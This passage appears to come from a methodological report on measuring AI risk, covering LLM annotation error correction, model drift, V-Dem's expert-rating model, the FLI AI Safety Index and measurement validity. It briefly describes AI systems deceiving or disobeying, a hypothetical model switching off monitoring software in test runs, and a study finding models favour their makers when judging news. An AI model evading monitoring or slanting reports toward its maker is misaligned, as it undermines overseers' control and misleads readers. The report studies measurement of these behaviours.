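*F* = *rT* + *f*(*N* − *T*).

Solving for *T* gives

*T* = (*F* − *fN*) / (*r* − *f*).

This is (18.9 − 10) / 0.89 = 10 for the original news and (28.8 − 19.9) / 0.89 = 10 for the doubled news.

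The correction is very sensitive to *f*. Suppose the monitor estimates *f* by having people check 300 irrelevant reports, and finds that the model flagged three. The estimate is then 1%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The corrected count is about 19 incidents at the lower end of that interval, but at the upper end it is negative, which is impossible. To get a useful answer, the monitor would need to check thousands of irrelevant reports.

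The correction also assumes that the error rates stay the same. If a model wrongly flags speculative articles about future dangers more often than product reviews, its false-positive rate will rise when newspapers publish more speculation. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that the errors of models labeling online conversations depended on where a comment came in the conversation. Correcting for measured error rates did not remove the resulting bias.

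### Combining machine labels with a human sample

Another method, called prediction-powered inference, estimates the model's net error directly, without assuming fixed error rates. People code a random sample of the articles the model coded. Researchers then measure how far the model's count is off in the sample and apply that correction to the whole collection. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) explains the method with the example of counting news articles about protests.

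Suppose a model labels 10,000 articles and flags 520 of them (5.2%) as reporting incidents. People then code a random sample of 500 and find 20 that do. The model flagged 18 of those 20, plus 8 irrelevant articles. It therefore flagged 26 articles in the sample, or 5.2%, when the true share was 4.0%, an overstatement of 1.2 points. Subtracting 1.2 points from the model's 5.2% for the whole collection gives an estimate of 4.0%, or 400 articles.

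The uncertainty comes from both sets of labels. Halterman and Keith's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of

estimate ± 1.96 × √(*s*²ₘ/*N* + *s*²ₑ/*n*),

where *s*²ₘ is the variance of the model's labels across all *N* articles, and *s*²ₑ is the variance of its errors across the *n* articles that people coded. In this example the interval runs from about 270 to 530 articles. With only the human sample it would run from about 230 to 570, so the machine labels help, but not by much. If the model had made twice as many errors in the sample, they wouldn't have helped at all.

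*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that the method becomes more efficient if researchers keep the model's probability for each label instead of only its final choice. An article with a 51% probability of describing an incident then counts differently from one with a 99% probability.

When incidents are very rare, a simple random sample contains too few of them. A monitor can instead check every flagged article and a random share of the rest. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes design-based supervised learning, an estimator that allows for such unequal sampling. It remains valid even if the model is badly biased, as long as every article has a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

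With the original 1,000 reports, people could read all 19 flagged ones and keep the 9 true ones. They could then read a tenth of the 981 unflagged reports and count each incident in that sample as ten. The one missed incident has a 10% chance of being in the sample, so the estimate would be either 9 or 19. It is right on average but too erratic for a monthly chart. Pooling a year's reports would give a steadier figure.

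A monitor should repeat the human check in every period, because a correction from 2025 may be wrong for 2026. It may also need separate corrections for different kinds of news. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) corrected a model's labels with 1,000 randomly chosen, human-coded posts. It repeated the calculation separately for each political camp, in case the model's errors differed between camps.

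None of these methods can fix an unclear codebook. Halterman and Keith note that ACLED doesn't count hunger strikes as protests, while CAMEO does. If a codebook doesn't settle such questions, the human labels may not match what the researchers wanted to measure, and the correction then adjusts the machine's count to match the wrong labels. For articles that remain ambiguous under a good codebook, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting bounds. A monitor with 400 clear incidents and 60 ambiguous ones would publish a range of 400 to 460.

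### When the coding model changes

A better model can also create a false trend. Suppose the monitor in the table replaces its model with one that has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. On the original 1,000 reports, flags fall by almost a quarter, from 18.9 to about 14.5. Readers would see an apparent improvement in AI safety that came entirely from the change of model.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In product drift, the provider retires a model or redirects requests to another. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but changes how it is delivered, for example by altering safety filters or default settings. Users may not notice either change, because the name they use to call the model can stay the same.

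*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a possible example of a model being updated without notice. Researchers used a dated version of GPT-4o to evaluate other AI agents, and found a strong effect on the agents' behaviour across eight runs in May 2026. In June they repeated the experiment with the same settings and model name, and the effect was zero in all eight runs. They consider a silent update the only plausible explanation, but they had no direct evidence of one.

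*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises researchers to log the model version, prompt, settings and date of every request. If reproducibility is especially important, it suggests they run an open-weight model on their own computers, so that the model's files stay the same. Such a model may be less accurate than the best commercial one and will eventually become outdated.

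*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends detecting drift by having the model recode a fixed set of human-coded texts after every update. In its illustration, a fall in kappa from 0.61 to 0.58 is acceptable, but a further fall to 0.53 triggers a warning. A monitor should also compare the number of flags between runs, since a model can become more lenient without much change in kappa.

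If a monitor has to replace its model, it can run the old and new models together for several months and publish both series. It can also recode its whole archive with the new model. That puts the full series on one standard, but the new model may have learned during training how old stories turned out. It might correctly reject a 2024 rumour that the press later disproved, yet accept a similar rumour from last week. The early years would then look safer than recent ones.

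### Models that score news about their makers

Many AI incidents involve the companies whose models do the coding. AIM, for instance, uses OpenAI models to label news about OpenAI. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models treat their own makers more gently. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories and asked about them in 25 ways. Other models then rated how favourable the answers were to the company in the story.

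Finke and Casper found that models from four companies favoured their makers, by 14.8% of the whole rating scale for xAI, 8.2% for DeepSeek, 4.7% for Anthropic and 3.6% for OpenAI. They found no such bias in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. For each of the four companies with a bias, the newest and most capable model tested showed the least, though it may also have been better at detecting that it was being tested.

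If Anthropic's bias applied equally to a severity score from 0 to 10, it would lower that score by about half a point. This could matter to a monitor with a strict cut-off, such as *Scheming in the wild*, in which most incidents had exactly the minimum score. But Finke and Casper's results combine many kinds of question, including requests for advice and summaries, and only one of the 25 asked for a severity score. The researchers found no bias towards a model's own maker when models rated other models' answers against written criteria. Coding with a detailed codebook is more like that task than like giving advice.

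The direction of the bias isn't always predictable. *Value Leakage* (2026) showed models a post tagged with a company's name, then asked them to estimate the chance that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. The tag "OpenAI" made no difference to GPT-5.5's estimate, while the tag "Google" lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by about 3.9%.

A monitor can test its model by having it code the same article twice, once with the real company name and once with a competitor's. It could also hide company names from the model, though famous incidents may still be recognisable. Finke and Casper suggest that researchers use models from more than one company, or no AI at all, for politically sensitive work. A reasonable compromise for an AI-risk monitor would be to have people check every severity score that a model gives to an incident involving the model's maker.

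## Estimating a scale from expert ratings

Two careful raters can agree on every fact of a case and still score it differently, because they disagree about how bad something has to be to count as "serious". Most projects that collect expert scores average them. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), the democracy project in Gothenburg, instead estimates how each expert uses the scale and adjusts for it. An AI monitor that relies on severity scores or expert grades could use parts of this method.

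### Why averages mislead

V-Dem asks experts how free a country was from political killings in a given year. The lowest of the five answers describes systematic killings, usually approved by top leaders, and the highest describes none. In between, experts decide whether the authorities respected this freedom "weakly", "somewhat" or "mostly". As Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) point out in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, one expert's "somewhat" may be another's "mostly". Even experts who all choose "mostly" may have different levels of violence in mind.

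Taking a simple average of expert ratings means assuming that all the experts know the subject equally well and read the scale in the same way (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2017, *IRT models for expert-coded panel data*). Both assumptions become less plausible as a project grows. More than 5,000 experts have contributed to V-Dem, and typically about five rate each country and year (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026, *V-Dem Methodology v16*).

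### The measurement model

V-Dem's model comes from item response theory, which researchers have long used to estimate students' ability from their answers to exam questions of varying difficulty. V-Dem's statisticians use the model to estimate a country's position on a continuous scale from the ratings of experts who vary in strictness.

The model assumes that each expert perceives the country's true position with some random error, then picks the category that the perception falls into. If the categories are numbered 1 to 5 from worst to best, the probability that expert *r* chooses category *k* is

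Pr(rating = *k*) = Φ(γᵣ,ₖ − βᵣ*z*) − Φ(γᵣ,ₖ₋₁ − βᵣ*z*).

- *z* is the latent value, meaning the country's true level of freedom from political killings in that period.
- βᵣ is the expert's reliability. The higher it is, the smaller the expert's random errors. An expert with a reliability near zero would give much the same mix of ratings to any country.
- γᵣ,ₖ is a threshold, the point at which the expert switches from category *k* to category *k* + 1. The bottom category has no lower limit and the top one has no upper limit.
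- Φ gives the probability that a random error drawn from a standard normal distribution is below a given value.

The model multiplies the latent value by the expert's reliability and adds a random error. The expert gives category *k* if the result lies between thresholds *k* − 1 and *k*.

The ratings are the only observed quantities, so the model has to estimate the rest together. It starts from priors, which are distributions of plausible values before accounting for the ratings. The prior for reliability is centred on 1 and excludes negative values, because V-Dem assumes that no expert reads the scale backwards. The prior for thresholds places each expert's thresholds near the average for experts on the same country, and each country's average near a world average. The model can therefore use other experts' thresholds to estimate the lower thresholds of an expert who has used only the top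 two categories.

The prior for the latent value is centred on the average rating for that country and period, weighted by the experts' stated confidence. It is wide enough for the model to move away from this average when the ratings contain evidence that experts use the scale differently.

V-Dem also tries not to count one judgement many times. Its website lets experts drag a single rating across a long period, so 60 identical yearly ratings may reflect one decision. The model therefore treats any stretch in which no expert's rating changes as a single observation. Otherwise, experts on northern European countries would look very reliable because they gave the same top ratings for decades.

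### A strict and a lenient expert

Suppose two experts rate the same country, whose latent value is 0.5. Both have a reliability of 2, but one is stricter and requires a higher value before moving up a category.

| Threshold between categories | Lenient expert | Strict expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −4 | −2 |
| 2 and 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 and 5 | 2 | 4 |

The latent value times the reliability is 1, which falls in category 4 for the lenient expert and category 3 for the strict expert. Because of random error, each expert has only a 68% chance of giving that rating. If the lenient expert were half as reliable but switched categories at the same latent values, the chance of a 4 would be 38%.

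Now suppose the ratings are 4 and 3, and the model has to infer the latent value from them. If it already has good estimates of the thresholds, the two ratings don't conflict, since both fit a latent value of 0.5 best. A prior centred on 0, chosen for simplicity, pulls the estimate down to about 0.43.

The model's advantage over an average is clearest when the panel changes. If the strict expert retires, the average rating rises from 3.5 to 4, although nothing has changed in the country. The model's estimate falls only from 0.43 to 0.37, and its standard deviation grows from 0.38 to 0.50 because there is less evidence.

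The model estimates the thresholds from cases that both experts have rated. If the strict expert usually rates one category lower, but the two sets of ratings rise and fall together, the model attributes the gap to thresholds. If the gap changes direction unpredictably, the model lowers its estimate of one or both experts' reliability. Under V-Dem's priors, a gap as wide as the one in this example is very unlikely between experts on the same country, so the model would correct only part of it unless both had rated many of the same periods.

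### Making countries comparable

Most V-Dem experts rate only one country. If country A's experts and country B's experts all give their country a 4, the countries may be equally free, or B's experts may be more lenient.

Bridge coding can help settle this. A bridge coder is an expert on one country who also rates a second one over a long period. Suppose an expert on A gives A a 4 and B a 2, for years in which B's own experts gave B a 4. The model will treat B's experts as probably lenient and lower its estimate for B. This works only if the bridge coder applies the same standards to both countries, and Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that some may not. Someone who follows a foreign country mainly through the news might judge it by the worst events reported.

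Other experts, called lateral coders, rate several countries for a single year, usually 2012. Some rated a country very differently from the experts who had covered its whole history, so the country's score could jump in that year. V-Dem now uses lateral ratings to estimate thresholds but leaves them out of the country's own score. Pemstein and colleagues accept that including them would, in principle, make that year's score more accurate, but excluding them keeps the series consistent, which is a reasonable priority for a trend line.

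Few experts know enough to rate several countries, so since 2016 V-Dem has also used anchoring vignettes. These are short descriptions of invented countries, with no names or dates, that every expert can rate. Because the experts all get the same facts, differences between their ratings mostly reflect differences in their standards. V-Dem tries to write vignettes that fall near the boundary between two categories, because those ratings reveal the most about an expert's threshold. Vignettes can fail if experts disagree about which of two invented countries is worse. V-Dem replaced about 20% of them in 2018 for performing badly.

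### Few raters or little overlap

The Netherlands shows what can happen when there is too little overlap. V-Dem's statisticians tried the standard prior, which is centred on 0 for every case. It pulled Dutch scores for freedom from political killings outside the Nazi occupation towards the middle of the scale, even though the experts had rated the country highly. The estimate also fell for 2013–2014, the only period when all the experts agreed there were no political killings.

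V-Dem fixed this by centring the prior on the average rating. But where few experts have rated other countries or vignettes, the estimate stays close to the simple average that the model was meant to improve on. For one to three countries, depending on the question, no rating connects their experts to the rest of the network.

V-Dem usually has only one expert per country for the years before 1900. It had these historical experts rate 1900–1920 as well, and many gave higher scores for those years than the experts on the modern period did, probably because they were used to the 19th century, when most countries were less free. V-Dem subtracts the average difference when it sets the prior, but it still tells users to be cautious about changes around the date when one group takes over from the other.

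Newly recruited experts caused a similar problem. Those who rated only the years since 2005 may have been comparing each year with the recent past, while the original experts had the whole period since 1900 in mind. V-Dem now also asks new experts to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000. Since this change, new experts' ratings of recent years have been closer to those of the original experts.

### How well the model performs

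Researchers can't check V-Dem's estimates directly because nobody knows the true level of press freedom or political killings. Marquardt and Pemstein instead simulated expert ratings of cases whose true values they had set, keeping V-Dem's real pattern of which experts rated which countries. Models that allowed for differences in experts' reliability and thresholds came closer to the true values than simple averages did when the simulated experts differed in these ways, and performed about as well as the averages when they didn't.

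*Estimating latent traits from expert surveys* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2021) tested more methods under different assumptions about how experts arrive at their ratings. The mean performed about as well as the best models when expert error was low, and worse when it was high. The median was no better than the mean and usually worse. Models that estimated each expert's thresholds separately, without clustering similar experts, also did poorly, probably because most experts supply too few ratings. Both papers are by developers of V-Dem's model, but the second included simulations that violated some of the model's assumptions.

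For real data on political killings, the methods showed similar broad trends, but the averages had such wide margins of error that analysts could say little about changes within a country such as Turkey. A plain average may therefore be enough to show a large change, while a model is more useful for deciding whether a small change is real.

*What Makes Experts Reliable?* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2018) examined which experts the model estimates to be reliable, using six randomly chosen questions. Experts who varied their ratings more were more reliable on all six, perhaps because they paid closer attention to changes. More confident experts were more reliable on five. Experts who classed Sweden as undemocratic or North Korea as democratic were less reliable on four. Gender, age and type of employer showed no consistent relationship with reliability.

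The result for gender was important because most V-Dem experts are men. If women had seen a question differently, the model could have treated their view as random error and given it less weight. The model scores experts as more reliable when their ratings follow the same pattern as other experts' ratings, so the only expert to notice a covert campaign of killings might get a low reliability score.

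### Shifts that all raters share

The model can correct for differences between experts but not for an error that all of them make. Suppose every country's latent value were higher by *c* and each expert's thresholds were higher by βᵣ*c*. The two changes would cancel out, so the ratings would be as likely as before. The ratings can therefore be used to compare countries and experts with one another, but the overall level is set by the priors.

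An error shared by all experts does little harm if it stays constant. But the model uses one set of thresholds for each expert across all years. If every expert became stricter in 2026, ratings would drop and the model's estimates of freedom would fall, even if the countries had not changed. Researchers disagree about whether a shift like this has affected measures of democracy.

Vignettes could reveal such a shift if the same experts rated the same vignettes several years apart. They would not reveal a shared mistake about the facts, because experts get the facts from the vignette itself. If a government hid its killings from everyone, all the experts would rate it too highly, and their agreement would make the estimate look precise. Marquardt and Pemstein consider this problem very hard to solve after the data are collected, and suggest choosing experts who are unlikely to be biased or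 whose biases differ.

### How the AI Safety Index combines grades

The best-known panel of expert graders in AI safety works for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition of FLI's *AI Safety Index* grades nine AI companies in six domains, including risk assessment and governance. The index measures companies' safety practices rather than events, but its panel has the same problem as any panel that scores severity.

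FLI's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators and send it to seven independent reviewers. Each reviewer gives every company a letter grade in the domains that match their expertise, and decides how much weight to give each indicator. FLI converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains to get an overall score. FLI keeps the individual grades confidential.

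The reviewers receive written grading scales based on absolute standards, which should reduce differences in strictness. Averaging their grades doesn't correct for the differences that remain, and even small ones can change a published grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, with a score of 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. If five reviewers graded each domain, a grade one full letter higher from one reviewer in a single domain would have raised OpenAI's overall score by 0.03, enough to keep its C+.

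The panel also gained a member for this edition. If four returning reviewers again gave a company a C+ in every domain and a stricter newcomer gave it a D+, the average would be 2.1, and the company would drop to a C without having changed anything. The published grades don't show whether the new member was stricter or more lenient than the others. The list of indicators also changed, with new ones for safety incidents and military use, so scores for current harms aren't fully comparable with those of the previous edition.

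Rankings of companies within a domain are more trustworthy than comparisons between domains. A strict reviewer who grades all nine companies lowers all their grades, which mostly doesn't change their order. But different reviewers grade different domains. The Future of Life Institute reports that existential safety, meaning preparation for extreme risks from future AI, is the industry's weakest domain. Anthropic, for example, got a D+ in existential safety and a B+ in information sharing. Stricter reviewers in existential safety could explain part of the gap between domains, though probably not all of it.

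V-Dem's full model would not suit such a small panel. With 13 possible grades, each reviewer has 12 thresholds, and nine companies per domain are too few to estimate them. A simpler model could estimate a single number for each reviewer's strictness, especially if it combined grades from several domains and editions. In Marquardt and Pemstein's simulations, models of this kind fitted better than models with separate thresholds when experts differed most in how they used the scale.

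FLI could get the necessary overlap by having all seven reviewers grade the same domain. New reviewers could also grade some of the evidence from the previous edition, much as V-Dem's recruits rate earlier decades. But they would probably know the published results, which might influence their grades.

Invented companies would avoid that problem. One vignette might describe a developer that has a safety framework without numerical limits, gives one outside group two weeks to test each model before release, and has no public whistleblowing policy. If one reviewer gave it a C+ and another a D−, they would be applying different standards to the same facts. FLI could reuse a few vignettes in the next edition. If their average grade fell from a C to a D+, the panel would have become stricter, and a similar fall for real companies would not be evidence that their practices had worsened.

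The reviewers might have good reason to become stricter, because a safeguard that was adequate for a 2024 model may be inadequate for a much more capable one. FLI could publish two series, one with the grades as given and one adjusted for the change in standards. Readers could then tell whether a company's grade fell because the company did less or because the panel expected more.

Publishing individual grades would let outsiders test all this. V-Dem releases each expert's ratings, as Coppedge and colleagues note. That is harder for FLI because it names its seven reviewers, but it could at least publish the highest and lowest grade for each company in each domain. At present, readers can't tell whether a score of 2.0 means every reviewer gave a C or half gave a B and half a D.

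Even a perfect adjustment for strictness would not remove errors that the reviewers share. They all work from evidence collected by staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), much of it published by the companies themselves, and FLI acknowledges that it can't independently verify the companies' claims. If a company concealed a failed safety test, all the reviewers would probably grade that company too generously.

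## Whether a score measures the intended concept

Even if FLI's reviewers had complete evidence and identical standards, their grades would measure how carefully companies behave, which is only one of the things people mean by AI risk. Political scientists have the same problem when they measure democracy. They have developed ways to test whether a score measures the concept it is named after, but they still disagree about whether democracy is really declining, as the best-known scores show.

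### From a concept to a score

*Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) distinguishes four levels, from concept to scores. The background concept is the whole range of meanings people attach to a word such as "democracy". The systematized concept is the definition a researcher adopts. Indicators are the procedures for scoring cases, and scores are the results.

V-Dem's work contains all four. In *The Methodology of Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem)*, Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2018) find seven principles in the literature on democracy, including an electoral, a liberal and an egalitarian one. V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index divides the electoral principle into five parts: suffrage, elected officials, freedom of association, freedom of expression and clean elections. The indicators include expert ratings of vote buying and media censorship. On this index, China scores 0.10 out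 of 1 for 1989.

Adcock and Collier, like Öberg in the dispute over UCDP, judge validity against the researcher's own definition, so an objection to V-Dem's definition of democracy doesn't make its scores invalid. They recommend three kinds of evidence for validity.

Content validation means checking whether the indicators leave out part of the concept or include something outside it. Pamela Paxton found that several scholars, including Polity's Ted Gurr, defined democracy as requiring universal suffrage but used indicators that covered only men's right to vote. Freedom House's indicators are harder to check because, according to a 2002 review by Munck and Verkuilen, it had no clearly specified concept of democracy to compare them with.

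Convergent validation tests whether different indicators of the same concept agree. Polity, Freedom House and V-Dem democracy scores are highly correlated, which is encouraging, but indicators can also agree because they share a bias. Bollen and Paxton used a statistical model to separate bias from real differences in democracy, and found that Raymond Gastil, who produced Freedom House's early ratings, gave higher scores to Catholic countries and traditional monarchies and lower ones to Marxist-Leninist states. Discriminant validation tests whether an indicator correlates less with measures of other concepts than with measures of its own. Voter turnout correlates weakly with other indicators of democracy, so Bollen concluded that it measures political participation instead.

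Nomological validation means assuming a well-supported causal claim is true and checking whether the scores fit it. One such claim is that democracies rarely fight each other. Zachary Elkins found strong support for it with a graded measure of democracy, but no statistically significant support with a measure that sorted countries into democracies and non-democracies. This favours graded scales like those of Polity, Freedom House and V-Dem. Researchers can't then use the same scores to test the same claim, because that would be circular. AI monitors also have few established causal claims to use, though they can test whether their scores predict later harm.

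### Is democracy declining?

V-Dem's average score across countries has fallen since 2012 and Freedom House's since 2005. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), asked whether facts that require little judgement show the same decline. For the most part they didn't:

- The share of elections that the ruling party lost has shown no clear trend since about 2000.
- Winners' vote shares have, if anything, fallen.
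- Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached a term limit 234 times. They tried to evade it 60 times and succeeded 34 times, again with no clear trend.
- The number of journalists in jail has risen since about 2000, but the number murdered has fallen since about 2008.

Little and Meng combined 12 indicators into an index, which in 2020 was close to its highest level ever.

They offered two explanations for the gap. Expert coders may all have become harsher, which V-Dem's rating model can't correct. Experts may also notice more violations because news coverage of democratic decline has increased, even if leaders commit no more than before. Treisman (2024), in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, adds that media coverage makes some ideas come to mind more easily.

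The other explanation is that leaders have switched to subtler methods, which objective indicators miss. Little and Meng doubted that this explains the whole gap, because leaders who quietly undermine democracy should win more elections. This nomological reasoning assumes that such methods work. Their later reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, accepts that leaders may be making more attempts to undermine democracy that fail because voters punish them.

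Ten researchers, several of whom run V-Dem, responded in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt et al., 2024). They first criticized the choice of indicators. The index gave China a perfect 1.00 every year from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Only four of the 12 indicators had data for China, and all four were easy to satisfy. Turkey's highest score was for 1980, the year of a military coup. Data were also more often missing for countries where V-Dem recorded a decline, which biases the global average against showing a decline.

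Knutsen and colleagues then looked for signs that V-Dem's experts had become harsher. Experts can revise their old ratings, but fewer than 1.4% did so from 2019 on, and their revisions weren't systematically more pessimistic. If experts had become more pessimistic in general, most countries' scores should also have fallen. But between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries clearly declined, 11 clearly improved and more than 100 showed no clear change.

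The evidence on revisions is weak because an expert who became stricter but left old ratings unchanged would create the false decline that Little and Meng suspect. The differences between countries are better evidence against a uniform shift in standards, but not against a shift that mainly affects countries in the news.

Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), tried to avoid both problems. They trained a model to predict each index from 26 observable facts, such as vote shares and changes of government, using only data from before 2000. They then used it to predict scores for later years, when coders might have grown harsher. The table shows the peak since 2001 and the latest value for each series, on a scale from 0 to 1.

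| Index | Published scores | Scores predicted from observable facts |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | 0.531 (2012) to 0.494 (2022) | 0.553 (2017) to 0.542 (2022) |
| Freedom House | 0.586 (2005) to 0.526 (2022) | 0.652 (2017) to 0.641 (2022) |
| Polity | 0.710 (2015) to 0.705 (2018) | 0.710 (2016) to 0.688 (2022) |

The predictions also decline, but later, and much less for V-Dem and Freedom House. Freedom House's scores began to fall just as it reworded some of its questions and increased its analysts from 14 to 23, so part of the decline may come from these changes. V-Dem's scores are lower than predicted for Hungary, India and Turkey, among others. We can't tell from the predictions whether its experts are too harsh on these countries or have noticed restrictions that don't show up in vote counts.

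In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (2024), Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues found that American political scientists who had coded for V-Dem, or were willing to, gave all 13 countries in their survey higher average ratings than those who were unwilling. V-Dem therefore doesn't seem to attract unusually pessimistic experts, but this comparison would miss a shift toward pessimism across the whole profession.

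*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom believed that global democracy had declined over the past decade. A random half answered a question about the world before one about their own country. On a scale where 0 means a substantial decline and 1 a substantial increase, this half rated their country's trend at 0.31, while the other half rated theirs at 0.35, a difference that could easily be chance. Oddly, answering the same question first lowered ratings of the trend in local restaurant quality from 0.71 to 0.63. A single survey question is a much weaker influence than years of alarming news, so the experiment doesn't rule out that such news gradually shifts experts' ratings.

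Marquardt and colleagues also simulated how V-Dem's indicators of liberal democracy would have changed since 2012 with different experts. The typical change was −0.03 with experts as pessimistic about the world as those in the survey, and +0.04 with equally optimistic experts. They call the effect minor because a change could range from −1 to 1, but the fall in V-Dem's global average is only 0.037. The comparison is rough, since the index combines many indicators, and experts may be pessimistic about the world because their own countries really have declined. Still, a bias that is small on the full scale could matter a great deal for a trend this small.

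Both sides agree that some countries have become less democratic. Little and Meng note that none of their critics disputes the stability of electoral competition. Freedom House's reply, *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (2024), attributes the gap to the wider range of indicators Freedom House uses. V-Dem's claim that democracy had returned to its 1986 level is about the average citizen and is therefore weighted by population, so a few large countries such as India have a big effect on it. It is unclear how much of the decline in scores comes from harsher coding and how much from changes that are hard to observe. An AI monitor that relies on expert severity scores could face the same dispute in ten years, which is another reason to reuse vignettes.

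### When correlation is the wrong test

Whether indicators should agree with each other depends on how they relate to the concept. Some indicators are effects of it. If a government restricts the press, editors drop stories, journalists avoid certain topics and regulators threaten broadcasters. All three indicators should then rise and fall together. As Adcock and Collier note, statistical models with latent variables conventionally treat indicators in this way, as

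*xᵢ* = λᵢη + εᵢ,

where η is the concept, *xᵢ* an indicator, λᵢ the strength of the link and εᵢ the error. If two indicators each correlate at 0.8 with the concept and their errors are independent, they should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. A correlation near zero would mean that at least one of them is a poor indicator.

Other indicators are parts of the concept. The total cost of AI incidents, for example, might be the sum of medical costs, stolen money and repairs to damaged systems. Fraud can rise while injuries fall, so these parts needn't correlate. An analyst who dropped injuries because they didn't correlate with fraud would be changing the definition of cost. The right test is content validation, which means checking whether the list of parts is complete and whether each belongs on it. A high correlation wouldn't prove that a part belongs either, since ice cream sales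 might rise along with fraud.

V-Dem uses both kinds. To measure clean elections, it gives more weight to expert ratings that vary together, which makes sense if they are all effects of how clean the elections are. It then combines clean elections with suffrage and the other three parts by a fixed rule, because V-Dem defines electoral democracy as requiring all five. A dictatorship can let every adult vote and still ban opposition parties, but the resulting weak correlation between suffrage and freedom of association is no reason to drop either.

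### Five meanings of "AI risk"

"AI risk" is a background concept with at least five possible meanings:

- **Capability** is what AI systems can do, including harmful things.
- **Tendency to misbehave** is how often a system deceives, disobeys or otherwise acts against its instructions when it has the opportunity.
- **Exposure** is how much people use AI systems or come into contact with them.
- **Strength of safeguards** is how well companies, governments and users prevent, detect or limit harm.
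- **Realised harm** is the damage that AI systems have already done.

Existing monitors measure different items on this list. AIM's incidents are evidence of realised harm, FLI's grades mainly concern safeguards, and the Loss of Control Observatory counts misbehaviour that users report, a count that depends on both tendency and exposure. IMD's clock is meant to combine several of these items in one number.

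The five can move in opposite directions. Suppose a company replaces its coding agent with a better one, and many more customers start using it.

| | Old agent | New agent | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: share of difficult tasks completed | 40% | 80% | Higher |
| Tendency: harmful actions attempted per 10,000 tasks | 10 | 5 | Lower |
| Exposure: tasks per month | 1 million | 6 million | Higher |
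| Safeguards: share of harmful actions blocked | 50% | 80% | Lower |
| Realised harm: harmful actions completed per month | 500 | 600 | Higher |

The new agent attempts 3,000 harmful actions a month (6 million × 5/10,000), and the safeguards stop 2,400 of them. The remaining 600 represent a 20% rise in harm, even though the agent misbehaves half as often and the safeguards are stronger. A newspaper could accurately report that AI risk had risen or fallen, depending on which row it used.

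Of the five, the first four are causes of future harm, which is what many readers understand by "risk". The fifth, realised harm, is partly an effect of those causes, but it can stay low for years while capability grows, especially if the danger is a rare catastrophe. Low correlations between the five are therefore not evidence against any of them. A monitor could publish five separate series, or choose one meaning and put it in the title, as in "reported harm from AI systems".

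### Events with no obvious direction

Some events could count as either good or bad news. Coders can handle these events under a codebook by recording which of the five meanings an event relates to, and assigning a direction only where the evidence supports one. The options would be "higher risk", "lower risk", "no change" and "undetermined".

**A new safety law.** Suppose a country begins to require outside testing of powerful AI models, three months after criminals used AI to shut down a hospital. The law may reduce risk, but legislators passed it because the danger seemed to be growing. Coders should enter the attack as its own event under realised harm, and the law under safeguards. They should score the law as "lower risk" once it is in force and regulators can penalise violations. A separate field can record that the attack prompted the law, without affecting the score, so that the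 monitor doesn't count the attack twice.

A bill that has not yet passed counts as "no change". If officials justify a law with secret evidence about what AI systems can do, coders can mark capability "undetermined" until someone publishes the evidence.

The rule about enforcement matters because a law's text can be misleading. In Little and Meng's index, China's score rose from 0.50 to 1.00 in 1982 because its new constitution limited leaders' terms, although the Communist Party still controlled every political office. Ecuador's president abolished term limits to run again, while Turkey's president adopted them as part of centralising power.

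Suppose an AI company reports that its newest model switched off monitoring software in 12 of 1,000 test runs. If the previous model did so in 30 of 1,000 runs of the same test, the tendency has fallen and the code is "lower risk", even though the report sounds alarming. If the test is new, the older model might have done better or worse, so the code is "undetermined". Coders can still record the new test under safeguards as an improvement in detection.

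Christopher Fariss argued that human rights monitors have become better at finding abuses, so coders who rely on their reports see more violations and score countries more harshly. A monitor of AI risk that treated every disclosure as a sign of higher risk would give the worst scores to the companies that searched hardest for problems. Treating every disclosure as good news would be just as wrong, because some reveal a real deterioration.

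Suppose a model gets the highest score so far on a test of finding security flaws in software. Coders can enter "higher risk" under capability, provided the company didn't train the model on the test questions. They should not enter anything under realised harm, since the skill could help criminals break into systems or help defenders repair them. Another field can record whether the capability has no known link to harm, a plausible link that experts have explained, or a documented case of harm. A chess record would have no known link, so an analyst interested in dangerous capabilities could leave it out.

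The monitor must not count "undetermined" events as zero when adding up the codes. Suppose that in one month coders mark 10 events as higher risk, 6 as lower and 24 as undetermined. Counting the undetermined events as zero gives a net increase of 4. But if their true directions were known, the net figure could be anywhere from −20 (if all 24 were lower) to +28 (if all 24 were higher). The monitor should publish the three counts separately so that readers can see how many events were undetermined.

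Researchers can also test a codebook on opposite events before using it. For example, coders could score both the passage and the repeal of the same law, or a company's decisions to start and to stop publishing test results. If coders mark both events in a pair as "higher risk", the rules have a built-in assumption that risk is rising, because the score goes up whichever event happens.

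## Combining scored events into an index

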